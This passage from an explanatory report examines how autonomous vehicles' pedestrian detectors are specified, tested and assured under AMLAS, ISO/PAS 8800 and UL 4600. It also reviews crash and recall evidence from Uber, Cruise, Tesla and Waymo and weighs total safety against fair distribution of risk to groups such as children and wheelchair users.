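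| How the misses are spread | Frames missed overall | People never detected in ten frames |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of frames in every encounter | 5% | 1 in 10 trillion |
| Half the frames in one encounter in ten, none elsewhere | 5% | 1 in 10,240 |
| Every frame in one encounter in twenty, none elsewhere | 5% | 1 in 20 |

All three detectors meet a requirement to detect pedestrians in 95% of frames. In the worst case, the misses may also be concentrated in one group of pedestrians. If children make up 3% of the pedestrians in a test, a detector that missed every child in every frame and 2% of the adults would still pass, with an overall miss rate of 4.94%.

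Stop signs are an easier example than pedestrians because manufacturers make them all alike. Most misses will come from temporary conditions such as glare, or from mud and branches on individual signs. Pedestrians differ in size, posture and equipment, and those differences last for the whole encounter. The BSI example has no requirement on how misses cluster, so a developer who copied its wording for pedestrians would not be required to check whether misses cluster around these differences.

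A better requirement counts encounters instead of frames and applies to each group separately. For example, in at least 99% of encounters with children, the detector might have to find the child in at least six of the ten frames before the braking point. This kind of requirement makes the effective test set much smaller.

### The data stage of AMLAS

Developers often use data in place of a specification and expect the model to do whatever the examples show. Hawkins and colleagues point out that this works badly for rare events such as safety incidents, because developers still have to show that the system controls the risk of those events. Under AMLAS, a dataset therefore has requirements of its own.

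Data management is the third of the method's six stages. The developers first write the data requirements, which must cover four properties, and a report that justifies the requirements. Then they collect and process the data, using altered or simulated examples to fill gaps where they can't get real ones, and log each decision. Next they check the datasets against the requirements and explain any discrepancy. Finally, they assemble these records into an argument.

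Relevance is how well the data match the place and the vehicle in which the model will work. An aerial photograph of a street is irrelevant to a car, and a requirement on the camera's position rules it out.

Completeness is how much of the operating domain the data cover. AMLAS illustrates the difficulty with 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obscuration, which make 16,856 combinations. The BSI example is more demanding because it calls for samples of every viable combination of its six features. Those features have 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 across 43 classes of sign, but the whole dataset contains about 52,000 images. Even after the developers rule out impossible combinations, many of the rest will probably have no image. The developers find too few images of heavy rain, so they generate synthetic ones. AMLAS acknowledges that most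 practical systems cannot achieve full completeness, and asks for evidence that the remaining gaps are not a problem.

Accuracy concerns the labels. In the BSI example, a box must contain the whole sign, including any hidden part. For pedestrians, AMLAS suggests recording the position of the part of the body nearest the road. Accuracy also depends on how annotators settle disagreements. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which a model made 30% fewer errors when specialists had resolved their disagreements together instead of by majority vote. The skin-tone labels for BDD100K also relied on a majority vote.

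Balance refers to how examples are distributed in a dataset. A dataset with equal numbers in every class can still be unbalanced in another way. For example, 93.6% of the data used to train one model for acute kidney failure came from men.

### Balance and real-world proportions

The BSI example requires equal numbers of every kind of road sign. To achieve this, its developers discard many of the speed-limit signs and merge several rare wildlife warnings into one class. Merging balances the count without adding any pictures. This may be harmless for wildlife signs if the car slows down for all of them. But a developer could also merge "child", "wheelchair user" and "adult" into "pedestrian", and the requirement would no longer reveal a shortage of pictures of children or wheelchair users.

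Equal numbers of examples for each kind of input are also a crude target. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), Salay and Czarnecki propose basing coverage on risk, with more examples of the inputs where an error would do the most harm. By that rule, the data should include more examples of children stepping out between parked cars than of distant adults on the far pavement.

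Verification data, which developers must not see, need yet another mix. AMLAS describes their purpose as testing models to breaking point, so the people who collect them look for difficult combinations that are rare in normal driving, such as fog with ice and an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road. This is debug testing, so its failure rate does not estimate the failure rate in normal driving.

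### A small argument for children at night

AMLAS sets out its arguments as diagrams, with claims at the top and evidence at the bottom. The claim that the data are sufficient depends on the claims that the data requirements are the right ones and that the data meet them. Hawkins and colleagues stress that good data cannot guarantee a safe model, so test results for the model support a separate branch of the argument.

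The table applies this to an imaginary robotaxi that drives at up to 50 km/h in a city at night. It needs about 21 metres to stop, and its developers want it to detect a child from at least 30 metres away.

| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim about the vehicle | The car detects a child near its path early enough to stop |
| Requirement on the detector | In at least 99% of encounters, it finds the child in six or more of the last ten frames before the 30-metre mark |
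| Relevance | Images come from the production camera at its real height, on streets in the service area |
| Completeness | Three age bands, lit and unlit streets, several postures, children in clear view and partly hidden |
| Accuracy | The team knows each child's age, boxes include hidden parts, and lidar measures distance |
| Balance | Training data contain far more children at night than the street does, and the test has 300 encounters per age band |
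| Evidence | Check of the data against these requirements, and results for each age band |

By the rule of three, 300 encounters without a failure support an upper limit of 1% on the detector's failure rate. If the detector fails once, the team needs about 470 encounters to support the same limit. The night images in EuroCity Persons are all stills and show 68 children, which is far too few.

Suppose the detector passes every test with the two older age bands but fails in two of the 300 encounters with children under seven. Both failures are among the 40 encounters in which a parked car hid the child's legs on an unlit street. The detector does not meet the requirement for the youngest band, because two failures in 300 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%. Under the conditions of those 40 encounters, the true rate could be as high as 15%.

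A critical reviewer would question even the good results, because nobody can send real children in front of a moving car, so the team must have used dummies or filmed children from a parked car. AMLAS allows a written rationale where data are impracticable to collect, and gives the example of a young child crossing in front of a fast car. Such a rationale explains why the data are missing, but it provides no evidence that the car would detect the child. The team could partly answer the objection by showing that the detector performs about as well on dummies as on real children in scenes that are safe to stage.

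The reviewer should also ask how many different children and streets appear in the 300 encounters. If the team has retrained the detector since the test, the results apply to a version that is no longer in the car.

### What follows when the evidence is thin

The developers could collect more examples of the youngest children and test again with fresh data. This is worthwhile only if the miss rate is still falling as the training set grows.

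Developers can also record a known insufficiency, which is a documented part of the operating domain where the detector does not meet its requirement. Under ISO/PAS 8800, as Hawkins summarises it, they have to report such cases to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. Recording an insufficiency protects people only if it leads to a change. For example, the team could rely on lidar for these encounters, provided it has evidence that lidar detects the children the camera misses, or it could limit the car to 30 km/h on unlit streets.

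The remaining option is to narrow the operating domain. Hawkins gives the example of a vehicle that may drive only up to a certain level of fog. The chosen sign detector kept its average precision at 0.90 or above until artificial haze reached a setting of 0.5. But that setting belongs to image-processing software, so the developers would have to establish what visibility it corresponds to on a real road, and the car would need some way to measure that visibility. The detector in the example is also meant to perform no worse in fog than a competent human driver. To show this, the developers would have to compare it with people, because an average precision of 0.90 doesn't measure how well a driver would do.

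A developer can exclude streets, speeds and hours of the night from the operating domain, but not children from a street where the car drives. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles, also requires the developer to argue that excluding a condition does not itself create unacceptable risk, according to the scope that UL (2023) published with the third edition. In one of its examples, a developer excludes snow but still has to deal with snow that nobody forecast. The developer argues in the safety case that the car can stop in its lane, and gives evidence that snow is rare enough there for occasional stops to be acceptable. A developer who excludes unlit streets would similarly have to plan for a power cut on a lit street.

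### Published examples

AMLAS contains parts of a safety case for pedestrian detection. One sample requirement is to identify any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and another is to do so whatever the person's pose. The 0.93 threshold has the same weakness as the 95% for stop signs, because the people missed could all belong to one group. The pose requirement would be hard for the public detectors that Khoshkdahan and colleagues audited to meet.

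Hawkins and colleagues also discuss reusing JAAD, an open dataset of pedestrians. The dataset covers a wide range of poses but a limited range of crossings, so they suggest that developers may need to justify its relevance to the streets where the car will drive. A team that reuses data has to repeat this reasoning for every property of the data, because the original collectors had other purposes.

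In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to the learned detector in SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator. They released the software and the complete safety case under an open-source licence, so an outsider can follow the argument from the hazard to the data. The BSI example gives only short summaries of each step, which are not enough to do this. But SMIRK has a deliberately minimal operating domain and its pedestrians are simulated, so its safety case shows how such an argument fits together but provides no evidence that a similar detector would find children on a real street.

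### What the standards add on data

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. Simkin (2023) notes in *AI and Functional Safety* that an annex has a section on the implications for machine learning. According to *Introducing The ML FMEA*, from the self-driving lorry developer Torc, the standard also calls for an analysis of the training process and identifies measurement data as a possible source of insufficiencies.

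ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is much more specific about data. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue with less formal agreement than a full standard. One chapter covers datasets from safety analysis and requirements through design, verification and validation to maintenance. According to Hawkins's list of the rules, developers must look for insufficiencies in the dataset, trace their root causes, and work out whether they could violate a safety requirement. Developers must also be able to trace each dataset requirement to a safety requirement. The rules govern the process, but developers decide which groups to consider and how many examples are enough.

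UL 4600 lists topics that a finished safety case has to address, including the effects of biased test and training data. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) found that the draft put to the vote required developers to support their claims about perception with at least the false negative and false positive rates. The standard sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*.

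Koopman and Widen explain that the writer of a safety case defines what "safe" means, and that acceptability under UL 4600 depends on the vehicle's overall risk, not on each risk separately. A vehicle with a low overall risk could therefore be judged acceptable even if it poses a high risk to a small group, unless the writer adds a limit for that group.

| Document | Edition in use in December 2026 | Revision |
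|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | First edition, June 2022 | Working draft since July 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, December 2024 | Replacement series registered in October 2026 |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, March 2023 | No fourth edition listed |

The planned successors to ISO/PAS 8800 would be full international standards. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define terms, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements. Later parts will cover particular methods such as machine learning. Work also began in June 2026 on two supporting reports. One will apply ISO/PAS 8800 to vehicle use cases. The other, DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026), could give developers shared measures if it covers groups of people.

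The ISO documents apply to road vehicles in series production, so they do not cover household robots. Fraunhofer IKS's *Dependable Person Detection* describes a similar sequence for factories, from safety requirements and data collection to tests and mitigation.

### Who chooses the groups

The argument about children at night works only because someone chose to list children and to separate those under seven. In the BSI example, the list of features comes from a study of the operating environment and the model's known weaknesses. Domain experts then suggest combinations of features that have caused problems for human drivers or earlier autonomous systems. The features all describe weather, light and the state of the sign, so a team that reused the list for pedestrians would have a dataset that covered rain thoroughly but didn't account for age or disability.

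AMLAS gives developers more of a prompt, since it mentions gender and race as features to balance. It also lists users among the people whose views can help set the acceptable level of risk. It would make sense to consult them earlier, while the team is writing the data requirements. A wheelchair user could tell the developers that some wheelchair users travel backwards, which an engineer working from a list of weather conditions is unlikely to think of. Consultation has limits, though, because users don't know which of their features cause a neural network to make mistakes.

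### Gaps that nobody has thought of

A dataset can meet every written requirement and still lack something the requirements left out. Developers cannot prove that no such gap exists, but they can estimate what share of future misses will have causes they have not yet seen. Suppose a team sorts 500 misses by cause and finds 20 whose cause appears only once. The Good–Turing estimate of that share is 20 divided by 500, or about 4%. If the estimate stays high as the team investigates more misses, its list of causes is far from complete.

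The estimate holds only if the 500 misses are a fair sample of all misses. Software that flags hard braking cannot provide such a sample, so the team needs another way to find misses, such as having people search randomly chosen recordings. The team must also monitor the system in use to keep the estimate up to date as streets and vehicles change.

Another response is to make safety depend less on recognising the person. A lidar-based check that stops the car for any solid object in its path works even if the system hasn't learned what a wheelchair looks like. This would make an unknown gap in the camera data less dangerous, but the check could cause needless braking and can't predict where the person will go next.

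### Models trained on vast data

Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples, particularly classifiers, but they expect its advice on requirements and data to help with other kinds of learning. Several of its steps are difficult to apply to an end-to-end model. Such a model may have learned from billions of miles of unlabelled video, so nobody can directly count the children in it, and the model may not output bounding boxes for a tester to check.

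Even the BSI example has a form of this problem. Its developers build the sign detector from a network that an autonomous truck had used, instead of training it from scratch. They argue that the driving scenes are similar enough for this to save time without compromising safety. The five data requirements apply to the images of signs, but not to the data used earlier to train the truck's network. Models that start from web-scale training have been trained on far more of this earlier data, often with no published record of its contents.

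A developer can check some aspects of a dataset's composition by labeling a random sample. If the developer labels 100,000 people chosen at random from the training video and wheelchair users make up one in 1,500, the sample will contain about 67 of them, enough to estimate their share to within about a quarter of its value. The developer can then detect a shortage without labeling the rest, but the estimate doesn't show whether the model learned to drive safely around wheelchair users.

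For such models, the safety case has to rely mostly on the tests rather than the training data. A requirement can specify what the car does, for example that it slows in time in 99% of encounters with a child at night. Relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance then apply mainly to the test encounters, which remain few enough to inspect. However, a failed test gives less guidance about what to fix. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists better tools for specifying data requirements as a research gap, which also affects conventional detectors.

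### Who can see the evidence

UL 4600 doesn't require a developer to show the safety case to anyone outside the company. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), by Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, explains that the assessor must be independent but may work for the same company. The assessor mainly checks whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts in the development team assess its technical substance. The assessment report states how far the developer has conformed to the standard but doesn't include the contents of the safety case.

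Such an audit can catch a missing document or a requirement with no test behind it. It is less likely to catch a poor choice of groups, because a safety case that omits wheelchair users can still be fully traceable. Regulators who review safety cases can ask for more, but disability organisations and independent researchers normally cannot.

Developers can publish the groups they tested, the number of independent encounters, the failures and the known insufficiencies without releasing their software or their recordings. They have legitimate reasons to protect the software, and recordings of identifiable children raise privacy problems. For the imaginary robotaxi, the one-line entry for the youngest children would read, "300 encounters at night, two failures, both on unlit streets with the child's legs hidden by a parked car."

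## What crashes, recalls and monitoring on the road show

Crash investigators can demand evidence that outsiders rarely see, including the vehicle's log of what it detected and when. They can often tell from the log which step failed. Finding out whether skewed data caused the failure would usually require examining the training data or retraining the model, and none of the official investigations described here has published such a test.

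### Uber, Cruise and Tesla

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, used the car's log to reconstruct the crash in its 2019 report. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily into the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but then delayed braking for one second because Uber had programmed it to avoid hard braking for false alarms. The safety driver was looking at a phone, which the NTSB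 named as the probable cause.

The NTSB also found that Uber's design did not allow for people crossing the road outside marked crossings. Engineers wrote this limitation into the software, so more pictures of pedestrians in the training data would not have removed it. Skewed data, with too few examples of people pushing bicycles, could explain why the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, but the NTSB did not test this.

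The suspicion is stronger for Cruise, the robotaxi company then owned by General Motors. In November 2023 The Intercept reported on internal safety documents warning that Cruise's cars might not take extra care around children. According to the documents, the company lacked data on situations such as a child falling over, riding a bicycle or suddenly leaving an adult's side. In one test a car detected a toddler-sized dummy and still hit it with a wing mirror. Cruise replied that its software detected children but sometimes failed to classify them as children, and that its cars had never hit a child on the road. Cruise itself suspected a shortage of data, but there was no crash to trace to it.

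A month earlier a Cruise car in San Francisco had dragged a woman about six metres after another car knocked her into its path. Engineers hired by Cruise found that the software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over. Her legs were in a camera's view, but the software did not track her. A person trapped under a car must be extremely rare in any training set, so skewed data could again have been the cause, but nobody has shown that they were.

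The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars, which drive mainly by camera and require a human driver to supervise. NHTSA asked whether the software could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. Training data with too few recordings of glare or dust could contribute to such crashes, but so could the cameras' own limits, and the four crashes are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

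### Comparing crash rates with human drivers

A single crash can show how a system fails, but estimating how often it fails requires knowing how much it has driven (its exposure). By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes involving these cars, regardless of fault, with the number expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The table shows crashes in which someone was reported injured.

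| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |

The intervals here come from the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. Seven crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 2.8 to 14.4 over that distance, and dividing those limits by the 93 crashes expected of human drivers gives the interval for pedestrians. This treats the human figure as exact, although it is an estimate. For example, Waymo raises the human injury figures to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would be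 about 63, and the reduction would still be 89%.

A company's choice of roads can distort the comparison more. Human drivers average 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo drives, but 1.95 in Phoenix. A fleet as safe as human drivers in each city would have 2.43 injury crashes per million miles if it did 90% of its driving in Phoenix and 10% in San Francisco. It would look 44% safer than human drivers if compared with the simple average of the two cities' rates, 4.33.

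Waymo reduces this problem by weighting the figures for human drivers according to how much its cars drive in each area. Crash rates are usually higher late at night, but Waymo does not adjust for time of day because the data on human mileage are annual averages. Waymo also notes that its cities had no significant snowfall, so the results can't show how the cars would do in snow.

Independent research also found a large reduction. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, the insurers' institute that ran the night braking tests, estimated that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. It counted 64 such crashes in almost 50 million miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. In Phoenix, the rate was 76% lower than for human drivers. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human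 drivers would have about two crashes over that distance at the study's average rate, so the Austin figure means very little.

The study left out freeways, where Waymo did not operate at the time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that robotaxis often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to be hurt and can lower the injury rate. Empty trips should have much less effect on injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, because they are outside the car. Waymo also did better than human drivers in a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). It had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

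I find the overall reduction in Waymo's crashes convincing, though it says nothing about other companies.

### Dusk, turns and crashes without mileage

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles that had automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles, matching crashes that happened in similar circumstances. Vehicles with automated driving systems were less likely to crash than human-driven ones in most scenarios, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely when turning. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that shadows and reflections at dawn and dusk may interfere with the sensors. Too few training recordings made in that light could also contribute, but the study did not examine training data.

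These ratios are easy to misread because the study had no mileage data. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, four of them at dawn or dusk, while automated vehicles have 17 crashes over the same distance, three of them at dawn or dusk. The odds that a crash happened at dawn or dusk are 4 to 96 for human drivers and 3 to 14 for automated vehicles, a ratio of 5.1, even though the automated vehicles had fewer crashes at those times. A high ratio can mean that a system is dangerous in that light, or only that it improves on human drivers less in that light than in other conditions.

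A later study, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), also compares types of crash without mileage, and states that this cannot show crash rates. It covers only driverless operation from 2021 to 2024 and separates turns across another vehicle's path from other turns. Waymo's 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections makes a general weakness in turning unlikely for its cars, although not every turn happens at an intersection. Waymo's published comparison has no separate result for dawn and dusk, so it doesn't settle whether its cars do worse at those times.

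### Which groups crash records can reveal

Companies that operate automated vehicles in the United States have to report crashes to NHTSA under its Standing General Order. The form has fields for the light, the weather, the kind of road user involved and the worst injury, but not for an injured pedestrian's age, disability or skin tone. A written description of the crash may mention that the person was a child, but researchers have to read the descriptions one at a time to find such details. IIHS had to read them just to decide which crashes were serious enough to compare, and it concluded that the reporting system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion of automated vehicles.

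Police reports normally give a person's age and sex. California's also have a field for race. The national database of fatal crashes adds race from death certificates and has codes for people using a wheelchair or cane. None of these standard records includes skin tone, which varies widely within any racial category. Waymo requests police reports only for crashes in which someone alleged a serious injury or death, so the published comparison doesn't use them for most of the company's pedestrian crashes.

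Even complete records would currently be little help in determining whether Waymo's cars reduce crashes with children as much as crashes with adults. Suppose children account for 10% of the 93 pedestrian crashes expected with human drivers, or 9.3 crashes. If Waymo's cars reduced crashes with both groups by 93%, they would be expected to injure children in about 0.7 crashes. If they reduced crashes with children by only 80%, the expected number would be 1.9. Two crashes with children would fit either case, since two or more would happen by chance about 16% of the time even if the reductions were equal.

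For wheelchair users, the wait would be much longer. They make up about one in 1,500 of the people in driving datasets. If their share of pedestrian crashes were the same, human drivers would have one pedestrian crash involving a wheelchair user every 4.4 billion miles in Waymo's areas. Waymo's cars drove 50.7 million miles between April and June 2026, and at that pace they would take more than 21 years to cover the distance. The real share of crashes may well be higher, but field data will not reveal a gap for wheelchair users any time soon.

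Miles are also a poor measure of how often cars encounter a particular group of people. A car that avoids school streets meets few children, so its rate of crashes with children can be low per mile but high per child encountered. A company could count encounters from its recordings, but people or a different detector would have to do the counting, since the car's own detector may have missed some of the children.

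On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA recorded that she ran into the road from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries. According to *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision near elementary* in the Santa Monica Daily Press, the car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) when it braked. A car at that speed needs about eight metres to stop if it takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If she came into view closer than that, even a perfect detector could not have prevented the collision, though a lower speed might have. The investigators' published findings are compatible with skewed data having contributed to the crash, but do not show that it did.

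### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and near misses

Because crashes are too rare to reveal most problems quickly, developers also monitor the inputs their models receive. One method summarises the model's internal representations of the training images by their average μ and their spread Σ. It then measures how far a new input x lies from them:

distance² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Dividing by the spread gives less weight to differences in directions where the training images vary a lot. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the car can slow down, or the software can save the recording for someone to examine. Other methods use the model's confidence or the disagreement between several models, as Jiang and colleagues did to find rare training examples.

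The difficulty with monitors that flag unfamiliar frames is the number of false alarms. Suppose one frame in 100,000 contains something unfamiliar, and a monitor flags 90% of those frames along with 1% of ordinary ones. At ten frames a second, it raises a false alarm about every ten seconds, and only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. A car can't brake for every flag, but a developer can use the flags to choose recordings for labelling, where a false alarm wastes only a reviewer's time.

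Monitors of this kind can also miss failures that affect small groups. One that examines each detected object cannot flag a child the detector missed. One that examines the whole frame may find nothing unusual, since a street with one distant child looks much like any other street. A model can also make errors when everything in view is familiar.

Near misses are another signal. A common definition uses the time to collision, which is the distance to a person divided by the speed at which the car is approaching them. A car moving at 10 metres a second towards a child 12 metres away has a time to collision of 1.2 seconds, and a developer might log anything below 1.5 seconds as a near miss. If there were 100 near misses for every crash, seven crashes would correspond to 700 near misses, enough to estimate the near-miss rate to within about 7%. But near misses predict crashes reliably only if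 the ratio between the two is similar for each group.

### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency judged it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

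Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long followed a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a bus as blocking it, and the car drove on. On this account, the fault came from the interaction between the existing rule and the new predictions, and Waymo did not attribute it to missed detections or skewed data. The rule had caused no such problem before the release, so a test of the new prediction method alone could easily have missed the fault.

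Waymo's monitoring caught the problem fairly early. It detected the first known case, which had not led to a traffic citation, on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles in stages between 5 and 17 November. By then the fault had led to 12 citations. Waymo declared a recall in December.

The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras that film passing cars, reported five more violations in November, after Waymo had announced software changes, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district's total reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to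 and from school, which would have narrowed the operating domain until a fix was proven, but Waymo declined.

At least one later violation had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, on 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other cars also passed the bus. The update had dealt with a rule in the software, but the car still depended on a person whose mistake could produce the same dangerous result.

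The car's question suggests that it was unsure about the bus's signals, possibly because the training data had too few examples of such signals. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes a statement in which Waymo mentions working with the district to collect data on various light patterns. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that skewed data contributed to some of the later violations, but this evidence does not confirm it.

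On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the recall update was complete. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which adds that the total number of incidents is not public.

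The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, in which the fleet would have driven some 18 million miles at its October pace. In the year after the update, the fleet drove well over 100 million miles. If 40% of the incidents came before the update was complete and 60% after, the rate per mile would have fallen by more than 70%. But the cars still passed buses that they should have waited for.

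A better measure would be the share of stopped school buses that the cars passed illegally. Education Week (2026) cites an estimate that US drivers illegally pass stopped school buses 42 million times a year, but the estimate doesn't include how many buses they stopped for. When Waymo updated its cars in November 2025, it said it believed they now did better than human drivers around school buses. Checking this would require knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers had each encountered.

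Suppose a fleet illegally passed one stopped bus in 200 before an update, and its developer wants to show that the rate is now below one in 2,000. By the rule of three, the cars would have to meet about 6,000 stopped buses without a violation. One violation would raise the number needed to about 9,500. Replaying recorded encounters through the new software can provide some evidence before release, but it can't show how a remote assistant will answer. After a violation like the one on 12 January, a developer would therefore need to reopen the safety case, list the assistant's possible error as a hazard, and test the whole sequence, from the bus's lights to the decision to move.

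## Average safety, fair distribution of risk, and the law

Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars could replace every human driver in a city of a million people, 10,000 of whom use wheelchairs. Human drivers kill 100 people there each year, including four wheelchair users. The fleet would kill 50, but eight of them would be wheelchair users, because it detects them badly. Its operator could slow the cars down, either everywhere or only on streets where wheelchair users are common. Either change would protect wheelchair users, but some passengers would go back to driving themselves, and more people would die in total than at normal speed.

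| Choice | Wheelchair users killed | Others killed | Total | Wheelchair users' yearly risk per 100,000 | Others' yearly risk per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 4 | 96 | 100 | 40 | 9.7 |
| Fleet at normal speed | 8 | 42 | 50 | 80 | 4.2 |
| Fleet slower on some streets | 3 | 53 | 56 | 30 | 5.4 |
| Fleet slow everywhere | 2 | 64 | 66 | 20 | 6.5 |

Someone who judges by total deaths will choose the fleet at normal speed. A rule that no group may be worse off than with human drivers excludes that fleet, and of those that remain, the one that slows down on some streets has the fewest deaths. Someone who gives priority to the people at greatest risk might prefer the fleet that is slow everywhere.

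### The case for the lowest total

Slotkin (2026), a neurosurgeon, argues in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that people hold self-driving cars to a standard they never apply to themselves, and that the resulting delay leads to deaths. He gives the example of a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo cars that stopped at dark junctions made the local news, although none crashed. On an average day, about 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers, and few of those deaths get much attention.

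The same reasoning favours the fleet at normal speed, since the six extra people who die if it slows down on some streets matter as much as anyone else. The economist John Harsanyi offered a more general argument for comparing total deaths. He held that a fair choice is one a person would make without knowing who they would be. Such a person would face a risk of 5 in 100,000 with the fleet at normal speed and 5.6 in 100,000 if it slows down on some streets, so they would choose normal speed.

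The best reply is that wheelchair users do know who they are. Their risk would double so that everyone else's could fall by more than half, and nobody has asked them whether they accept that. The argument about delay also holds only if the only alternative is to keep human drivers, but a fleet that slowed down on some streets would still save 44 of the 50 lives it saves at normal speed.

### The case for a minimum standard

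Koopman and Widen object to running the fleet at normal speed because it shifts risk from some people to others. Passengers get faster journeys, while wheelchair users face more danger. The law doesn't let human drivers make this kind of trade. A driver who carelessly runs someone over can't use the lives their good driving saved on other days as a defence.

One difficulty with a minimum standard is choosing which groups it protects. If a population is divided finely enough, some group will do worse under any new system, if only by chance, so a rule that protected every possible group would block every fleet. A regulator can avoid this by naming the groups in advance and stating how much evidence it needs for each.

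Another difficulty is that a rule against making anyone worse off uses existing risks as its baseline. In the example, wheelchair users are already four times as likely as other people to be killed by human drivers. A fixed limit on each group's risk would not depend on existing risks, but a regulator would have to justify the number.

### The case for equal or priority protection

People who favour equality object to the gap between groups even when everyone is safer than before. Whether the fleet that slows down on some streets widens that gap depends on how they measure it. A wheelchair user's risk is 4.1 times that of other people with human drivers and 5.6 times with the fleet, so the gap widens by this measure, although both groups are safer. But the difference between the two risks falls from about 30 per 100,000 to about 25. This view is also open to the levelling-down objection,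 because a city could reduce either measure by making people who do not use wheelchairs less safe.

Priority avoids that objection by giving extra weight to people at greater risk. If preventing a wheelchair user's death counts more than 2.2 times as much as preventing another death, slowing down on some streets is better than driving at normal speed. Slowing down everywhere is best only if the weight exceeds 11, because it saves one more wheelchair user but results in 11 more deaths among other people. Few people would defend a weight that high, and it is hard to say what the right weight is between one and 11.

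As with miss rates, setting a minimum safety standard for each named group and then minimizing total risk within that standard seems the most defensible approach. It prevents the fleet from doubling wheelchair users' risk without requiring anyone to weigh one group's lives against another's. It also allows extra care, such as slowing down near children, without anyone having to decide whether a child's life is worth more.

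### Labels, consent and crude categories

A regulator can enforce a minimum level of safety for wheelchair users only if someone has recorded which people in the tests use wheelchairs. European data protection law gives special protection to information about health and racial or ethnic origin, and that protection may cover labels for disability or skin tone on images of identifiable people. It does not cover age, though the law has extra safeguards for children's data.

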